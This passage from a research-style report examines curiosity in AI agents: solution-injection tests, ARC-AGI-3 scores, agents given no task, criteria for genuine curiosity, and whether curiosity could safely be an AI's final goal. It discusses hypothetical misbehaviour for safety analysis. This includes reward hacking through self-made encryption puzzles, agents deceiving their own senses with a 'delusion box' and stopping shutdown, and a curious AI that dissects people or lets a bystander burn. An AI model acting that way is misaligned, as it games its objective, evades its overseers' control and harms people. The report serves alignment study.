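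Engländer and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by having GLM-4.7 read the reasoning the agents wrote after each discovery and classify why they hadn't used the answer. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning usually didn't mention the answer, although gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in about half of the Terminal-Bench cases and then moved on.

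This is useful evidence against deliberate refusal, but it can't exclude a trained habit of passing over such files without comment. The classifier saw only three turns after each discovery, and it was one of the models under test. (The researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting quotations correct.)

Changing the filename is more informative. When the team put the answer in a README.md, which programmers routinely open, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts, about the same as the 37.1% for solution.sh. If the agent had been avoiding answer files out of honesty, it should have opened README.md more often. Obedience doesn't explain the Terminal-Bench result either, because the prompt included an order to read every file. When the team added a request to reflect on what the agent had just seen, the rate rose to 53.3%. Inattention is the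 best explanation for the files left unopened on Terminal-Bench.

On AppWorld, it remains plausible that the agents were just following instructions. Nearly all of them saw the command because the prompt told them to call up the help page. They then did the errand as the prompt described. Engländer and colleagues didn't test the command under an innocent name. It would help to plant something useful that isn't an answer, such as notes from an earlier failed attempt, and to state in the prompt that the agent may use anything it finds. An irrelevant file would also be a good control, because without one we don't know how often agents open files for no particular reason.

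The team tested gpt-oss-120b, two versions of GLM and fine-tuned versions of Command A, but no models from Anthropic or Google and none of OpenAI's flagship models. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 explored far more thoroughly than a small model under the same instructions, so stronger models may well follow up more often.

### Games that come without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which an agent makes no progress unless it investigates, unlike tasks that an agent with a workable plan can finish while ignoring a strange file. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to learn the rules by acting, infer a goal, and then plan how to reach it.

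Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to win by luck, but the designers checked that a million random moves wouldn't win any later level. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the designers try to make each game unlike existing ones, so an agent can't rely on knowing, for example, that keys open doors.

The score compares how many actions the agent needs with how many people needed the first time they played the game. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. According to The Decoder, an agent that needs fewer actions than a human still gets no more than full marks for a level, and later levels carry more weight.

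People can solve all the games. At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the setup ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This setup lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

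Later scores are less certain because they come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a secondary account of results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Date | ARC Prize's standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best frontier model at launch | March 2026 | 0.50% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
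| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Much of the gap between the two setups comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when the software kept the model's past reasoning and condensed old material to make room for new. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Rentschler and Roberts's much smaller agent depended on memory in the same way.

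These scores are good evidence of skilled exploration, because an agent that nearly matches human efficiency can't be trying moves at random and must learn something from most of them. They also show that we can't conclude from the solution-injection results that language-model agents in general are unable to use what they observe. The two tests involve different models and put them in different situations. In ARC-AGI-3 the agent starts without a plan, while in solution injection it already has one and would have to interrupt it.

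Winning doesn't show that the agent values discovery, because exploration improves the score only when it helps the agent win. An agent that kept trying unexplained objects after it knew how to finish a level would waste moves and could lose points.

Researchers could look for an attraction to novelty in the same games. On the last level, anything an agent learns about an untouched object has no later use in that game. If the agent is ahead of the human pace, it can also make a few extra moves without losing points, because the score is capped. Researchers could check whether it tries the object before finishing, then lower the move limit until it no longer does.

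### Left without a task

*ARC-AGI-3* does not state the goal, but a model trained on text about games can guess that there is one. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave models no task. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the program restarted the model and gave it the last message it had written. The models could store notes in memory and message a human operator, who replied but never wrote first. They could not run code.

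The 18 runs fell into three groups:

- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. All the runs of GPT-5 and o3 were of this kind. One o3 agent studied how ants find food, invented an algorithm that used "negative pheromones" as warnings, and wrote code to test it.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted what its first action in the next cycle would be, got it wrong, and designed a less demanding prediction.
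- In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 did this, with references to the ship of Theseus, Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended.

The prompt had already suggested much of this behaviour, which Szeider calls spontaneous. Each model was told that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and that it must proactively choose what to explore. The prompt also included a long description of the model's own unusual situation, which made that situation an obvious topic. In the Gemini run, the operator added that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. The agent then defined curiosity as an inner drive to reduce uncertainty, but after such a conversation, this definition is weak evidence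 that the agent has such a drive.

The agents also had almost nothing to discover, because the only new information from outside was the operator's replies. An agent trying to investigate could do little except write. The o3 agent, for example, debugged its code by imagining how it would run. An agent also could not show that it had lost interest by stopping, because the program restarted it every time.

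Szeider ran the models at a temperature of 0 to 0.2, which made their word choices nearly deterministic, so the similarity between runs of the same model is less striking than it looks. He attributes the patterns mainly to training on human writing. The study shows that models behave in characteristic ways when given no specific task, which is useful to know for agents that finish early or receive vague instructions. A test of curiosity would need a neutral prompt, something real to find out, and the option of doing nothing.

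### Five requirements for a curious agent

Some researchers think that the word "curiosity" doesn't fit these agents at all. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically". Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the first curiosity rewards in this report, is one of the authors. They point out that a deployed model is a fixed function from its context to probabilities for the next word. New observations change what goes into the function, but the function stays the same. They want to reserve the word for systems that meet these requirements:

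1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement survives when the original observations drop out of the context.
5. In open-ended work, the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

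The first four make an agent curious about a subject someone else has chosen, while the fifth applies only when no one has chosen a subject. The example is an agent that studies a new material. If it generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context, it is only sampling. A curious agent would keep rival hypotheses, predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the most informative experiment, and use what it learned to choose the next one.

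Most methods described as curious don't meet this standard. The bonus in Dai and colleagues' Curiosity-Driven Exploration measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer, so it concerns the model's output and not the environment. Reflexion retains what it learns as reflections on past failures, and Voyager as a library of useful programs, but neither scores its predictions, so they can't choose actions to improve them. Systems for automated discovery such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve work on problems set by people, so they don't meet the fifth requirement.

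Amayuelas and colleagues do accept some systems. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds, revises them as it acts, and chooses actions by the prediction errors it expects. It meets the first four requirements without changing the model's weights. A version that used learning progress instead of error did worse because progress was hard to estimate, a problem that small agents had too. AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth requirement. It records how strongly a model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards lines of inquiry that change the belief, but people still supply the data.

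### Whether learning within the context is enough

The main objection is that a language model does learn during an episode, because its predictions about the environment can improve as observations accumulate in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can satisfy the first two requirements, but argue that it fails the third, because the agent acts to complete its task and not to improve its predictions, and the fourth, because the improvement is lost when the context is gone.

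The reply about the fourth requirement is weak for agents that keep notes. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can write down how a game works and read the notes later. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing retention by clearing the context, keeping the agent's stored state, and checking whether its predictions stay accurate. An agent with good notes could pass this test. It is also doubtful that curiosity needs lasting memory, since a person who can't form new long-term memories may still open a box to see what is inside.

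The third requirement is harder to meet and closer to what earlier tests in this report were designed to measure. In the proposed test, the experimenter offers the agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. The experimenter then removes the agent's intrinsic signal, meaning whatever rewards it for learning, and checks whether the preference disappears. This second step works only for systems designed with a separate intrinsic signal, such as WorldLLM. An ordinary language model has no such signal to remove, even if training has given it a strong disposition to investigate.

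Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that curiosity has not been demonstrated in systems whose workings are hidden in a network, rather than that it is absent. This is more defensible than their slogan about stochastic exploration. They cite Engländer and colleagues as evidence that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions, but that experiment counted whether agents opened a file or ran a command and didn't measure predictions. ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence on the other side. An agent is unlikely to win its later levels efficiently without learning how the game responds, though the score doesn't show whether the agent chose its moves in order to learn.

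Part of the dispute is about definitions. A frozen policy that keeps seeking unfamiliar rooms has a curiosity drive in the sense used in this report, but it might not meet the third requirement if it never estimates what it will learn. An agent could also meet the first four requirements because its designers added a calculation of expected information, yet have no tendency to investigate anything outside its task. Experimenters can run the first half of the proposed test, the choice between two equally useful actions, on any agent without settling the definition. If the agent prefers the informative action, they can gradually increase what the agent must give up to take it, as in the lever tests.

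## Deciding whether curiosity should be a capable agent's final goal

If a capable agent turned out to give up reward to learn useless facts, its designers would have to decide whether to keep that trait. Most methods so far use curiosity to help an agent learn something else, but a few people have proposed making curiosity the main or only terminal goal of a very capable AI.

### Rewarding an agent for compressing what it sees

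Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated his learning-progress reward in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it observes, and a program keeps looking for a shorter description of the whole record. The agent's reward is the number of bits each shorter description saves. The law of gravity takes few symbols to write down but shortens the description of every falling apple, so discovering it would earn a large reward. A dark room and white noise earn nothing, because the room's description is already as short as it can be and the noise's can never be shortened.

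Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains science, art, music and jokes. In his account, a physicist chooses experiments that may reveal a new law, and a listener wants a song strange enough to contain a new pattern but familiar enough that the pattern can be learned. Apart from one study of where people look, his evidence is mostly anecdotal. For instance, when he was learning to juggle, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. The New Atlantis (2009) objected, in a report written during one of his talks, that people who love a Jackson Pollock painting are in awe of the painting, not of a simple equation that might lie behind it.

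In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber doesn't recommend curiosity as an agent's only goal. He accepts that many systems exist to solve problems set by others. He wants designers to build in curiosity because it should speed up learning when task rewards are rare and computing power is limited. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with such tasks, and openly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

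In a 2016 talk published as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls Schmidhuber making the bolder claim that compression progress is the only goal an AI needs, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art.

### The encrypted stream

Yudkowsky objected from the audience that an agent with this goal could build a machine that encrypts a long run of 1s with a secret key, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key. The encrypted stream looks random, so at first the agent has to store all of it. Once it has the key, it can shorten the description to "a run of 1s, encrypted with this key", and it gets an enormous reward even though it has learned nothing anyone would care about. It can then repeat the process with a new key.

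In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) gives a formal version that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. He shows that it depends on how the agent measures description length. Suppose the stream has a billion bits and the key has 256. The table leaves out the decryption program, which is short and fixed in length.

| What the agent counts | Bits before the key | Bits after the key | Reward |
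|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest description, however slow to run | About 256 | About 256 | About 0 |
| Length plus the logarithm of the running time | About 520 | About 290 | About 230 |
| Best description that a real agent can find | 1,000,000,000 | About 256 | About 1,000,000,000 |

The agent in the first row needs only the first 256 bits or so of the stream, because a program can try every possible key until one reproduces those bits. Revealing the key then saves nothing, so the objection disappears. But the search could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, more than any real computer could make. Schmidhuber intends his principle for agents with limited computing power, which are in the third row.

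Looks gives a much lower figure for the reward in the second row, roughly the logarithm of the key's length, but this seems to be a slip. Searching through the 2ⁿ possible keys of length n takes at least 2ⁿ steps, and the logarithm of that is n, so the reward is roughly the key's length. Penalizing running time in this way therefore limits the exploit without removing it.

Looks suggests weighting the data so that progress on books or images of faces counts and progress on encrypted junk doesn't. This would work with the right weights, but the designers would then have to specify what is worth knowing, and compression progress was appealing because they wouldn't have to.

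*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines interestingness as a guide to how much compression progress is still to come. It presents this as a way for self-improving systems to choose tasks and data with potential for progress. Curiosity is then a means to improvement, which is a more modest role than a final goal. If interestingness were the final goal, Yudkowsky's objection would still apply, because an agent that built the encryption machine would know that a lot of compression progress was coming.

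### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

In July 2023, Elon Musk proposed that his new company, xAI, could make a superintelligent AI safe by making it maximally curious and truth-seeking. He thought an AI that was trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might become the opposite, which is known online as the Waluigi effect.

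The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that such an AI would be dangerous and that nobody would know how to build it. Scientists find fruit flies interesting, but their interest does little to benefit the flies. An AI that finds people interesting might make half of them happy and half of them miserable to compare the two groups. Or it might learn enough about happy people and move on to another subject. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, kill the original people, and run simulations that use few resources.

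Soares made a similar objection in a footnote to his essay on curiosity, arguing that keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. A powerful AI would have more options than people or bare rock, which weakens the comparison with Mars. It could turn the same matter and energy into telescopes, particle accelerators or creatures of its own design. Humanity would survive on these terms only if it always remained the most interesting possible use of the resources it needs.

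A defender could answer that a curious AI should avoid destroying anything it can't replace. It can't know what it will want to find out later, and a scan might omit something it turns out to need. This is a good reason for caution while the AI knows little about people. But the reason weakens as the AI learns more, and a small captive population might be enough to satisfy its curiosity.

Musk's question about whose morality to program also applies to curiosity. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that human curiosity is selective. A child may love dinosaurs and be bored by history homework, and most people would rather hear gossip than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. To build an AI with human-like curiosity, designers would have to reconcile many people's preferences about which facts matter, turn the result into a training objective, and make sure the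 AI adopted it. They would face the same three problems in giving it human morality.

Alexander sees little evidence that the Waluigi effect happens outside contrived examples. If it did, he adds, a curious AI could also flip to the opposite goal and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

### What a trained AI might mean by curiosity

Alexander's other argument is that training can't reliably install this goal. Suppose developers reward an AI for everything it does that looks curious, and it ends up exploring the jungles of Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Several different goals would produce this behaviour:

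- It may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and would then do best by emptying the solar system, because nothing would be left to be wrong about.
- It may be curious only about things that already exist, and prevent people from having children because new people would complicate the picture.
- It may be attracted to complexity in the statistical sense, and prefer random noise to people.

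Turner's warning that a reward doesn't determine an agent's goal applies here too, and the stakes are much higher. Different curiosity goals also fail in different ways. An AI whose goal is to have no uncertainty benefits from a simpler world, while one whose goal is to keep reducing its uncertainty needs a supply of things it doesn't yet know. Noise would attract an AI whose goal is surprise, but not one whose goal is learning progress. A designer who could choose between these goals could avoid some of the outcomes Alexander describes, though Alexander doubts that anyone can make an AI reliably hold the goal they choose.

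### Ideal agents that want only knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau and his colleagues have studied what an agent would do if it wanted nothing but knowledge and had unlimited computing power. Such an agent starts with a list of possible worlds. Each world ν is a program that gives the probability of every observation after every action, and the agent assigns it a weight w(ν), its degree of belief that this is the real world. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The information gained is

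IG = Σ w(ν after) × log(w(ν after) / w(ν before)),

summed over all the worlds. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected information gain over its next m steps.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this information-seeking agent, which Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2013, from Orseau's 2011 entropy-seeking agent. The 2011 agent maximises expected surprise, measured as −log probability. Gruaz and colleagues tested the same reward in their mazes.

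The two agents make the same choices if every possible world is deterministic. If some worlds contain chance, the entropy-seeking agent gets stuck watching the noisy television. The information-seeking agent doesn't, because noise that is equally likely in every possible world doesn't change the weight it gives each world. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of ideal agents, shows the same difference in a small grid where the agents start next to a source of noise. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

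The information-seeking agent is immune to noise only under strong assumptions. The real world must be on the agent's list of possible worlds, and the agent must have more computing power than any machine could have. Its program must also run outside the world, where the agent's actions can't damage it.

Even this ideal agent would offer people little protection. The formula measures changes in the agent's beliefs about which world is real, regardless of whether it learns by talking to people or by dissecting them. If its initial uncertainty is finite, so is the total information it can gain. As Alexander feared, once it had learned what it could from people, it would gain nothing by keeping them alive. And because it looks only m steps ahead, it would destroy a source of knowledge that could have lasted for centuries if destroying it taught the agent slightly more within those steps.

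### Which agents would deceive their own senses?

An agent whose goal is to receive certain observations can get them by changing the world or by tampering with its sensors. In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared how four ideal agents would behave if each had a "delusion box" that let it replace its incoming observations with any it chose.

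| Agent | What it wants | Would it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | High observed reward | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal seeker | Observations that match its goal | Yes, to show itself that it has succeeded |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Information about the world | No, because observations it invents teach it nothing |

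Someone who worries that a powerful AI will seize control of its own reward signal has a reason to prefer the knowledge seeker, which needs working senses. But the knowledge seeker's interest in the real world also makes it dangerous to people. The reinforcement learner might stay in its box, although it too would have a reason to stop anyone from switching the box off.

The result also depends on the agent having unlimited computing power. An ideal agent learns nothing from running a program it wrote, because it already knows what the program will output. A limited agent may not be able to predict the output, which is why the encryption machine would work on it. A real AI that wanted knowledge could therefore still end up making puzzles for itself.

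### Exploring until something fatal happens

A curious agent may also accidentally destroy itself or something else. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this is unavoidable for agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. Their theorem is about agents that explore to find reward.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, the gap

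V*(h) − V(h)

shrinks to zero with probability 1 as its history h grows. V* is the highest average reward that anyone could expect from the agent's present position, with later rewards discounted, and V is what the agent itself can expect. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the comparison starts from the agent's present position, an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit counts as optimal, since nobody could do better from there.

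The theorem needs one assumption about the real world, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It rules out any way of getting close to the maximum reward forever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a kind of situation keeps coming up, and the agent tries some plan there only a finite number of times, for instance five.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is 1.
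3. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and can't tell them apart.
4. In the second world, the best policy is worth 1 whenever the agent could make that attempt, while the agent's own policy stays below 1 because of No Heaven. The gap never closes, so the agent doesn't have the guarantee.
5. An agent that has the guarantee must therefore try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps coming up.
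6. If one of those plans has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero. With ε = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it stops getting recognisable opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent with no way to harm itself can't do much. They point out that staff in psychiatric hospitals worry even about pens, since patients could use them to harm themselves. A weaker guarantee, which requires the gap to close only on average over time, leads to nearly the same conclusion.

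The theorem holds for any event, not just the agent's destruction. If the event is the loss of a city, an agent with the guarantee will eventually either cause it or lose the ability to cause it.

Designers of real agents shouldn't want this guarantee, because it requires the agent to take every computable possibility seriously, including that the thousandth leap from a cliff leads to paradise. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

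An agent that weighs the odds can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one button always gives 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that the second button will never work and a 25% chance that it works from the start, and it discounts by 0.9 per step. Trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59, more than the 0.5 from the safe button. If the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets 0, it is 99% sure that the button will never work. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it gives up, even though the button may still start working later. An agent that doesn't have to try everything runs this risk.

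The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent whose only goal is knowledge, because such an agent has no task reward. If it knows that it can be destroyed, it has a reason to protect itself, since destruction would end its learning, but it has no comparable reason to protect anyone else.

### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

Two of the three example agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss decide when to explore based on how much they expect to learn. One of them is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as distracted from reward by its inquisitiveness. Cohen and colleagues' new agent, Mentee, keeps this rule but leaves the exploring to a mentor, who could be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Otherwise it does what it currently expects will earn the most reward. Cohen and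 colleagues prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it asking for help goes to zero.

They tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than the three agents with optimality guarantees, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

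The test is small, and its mentor never makes a fatal mistake. Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so the agent could still walk into a trap because it wrongly believed the square was safe. It also gives up discoveries that require actions the mentor would never try.

### Using curiosity without making it the goal

A designer who wants some of curiosity's benefits can limit the total curiosity reward. If finishing a task earns 1 and the agent's curiosity rewards can never add up to more than 0.05, an agent that maximises the sum will never give up more than 0.05 of its task reward to explore. In the earlier example of an agent that never finishes, the curiosity reward was worth 2. Once the agent reaches the limit, though, it has no extra incentive to investigate anything else it meets, however surprising.

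The limit also protects only what the task reward measures. In an online discussion of curiosity and alignment, one participant imagined an AI choosing between saving him from a burning house and watching how people behave when they are on fire. With a low limit on its curiosity reward, the AI would save him if its task reward counted his life. If the task reward ignored bystanders, even a curiosity reward of 0.01 would be enough for the AI to let a bystander burn.

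Another option is to use curiosity only during training. The same participant expects a curiosity drive to be essential early on, but thinks developers could turn it off once the AI can judge for itself when information is useful. People can seek information without being curious about it, as when they read a very boring book because they need what is in it. Turning the drive off would also avoid leaving the AI with outdated interests. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that because human curiosity evolved before science existed, people were long satisfied with Thor as an explanation of lightning, and students often find the far more useful physics dull.

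However, switching off the reward may not remove the drive, so developers would still have to run tests like those with the levers. If the agent was not yet good at judging what is worth knowing, it would also cope less well with changes in the world after training.

The most cautious choice is to have the agent explore only when a task calls for it. For a similar reason, Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner can order it to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it starts dissecting people, whereas an AI built with curiosity as its goal may not obey. Exploration can still be harmful, because a task can call for dangerous experiments, so the agent may still need something like Mentee's mentor. This choice also gives up the faster learning that Schmidhuber wanted from a built-in drive when task rewards are rare. And the agent would ignore discoveries unrelated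 to its tasks unless somebody asked it to look for them.
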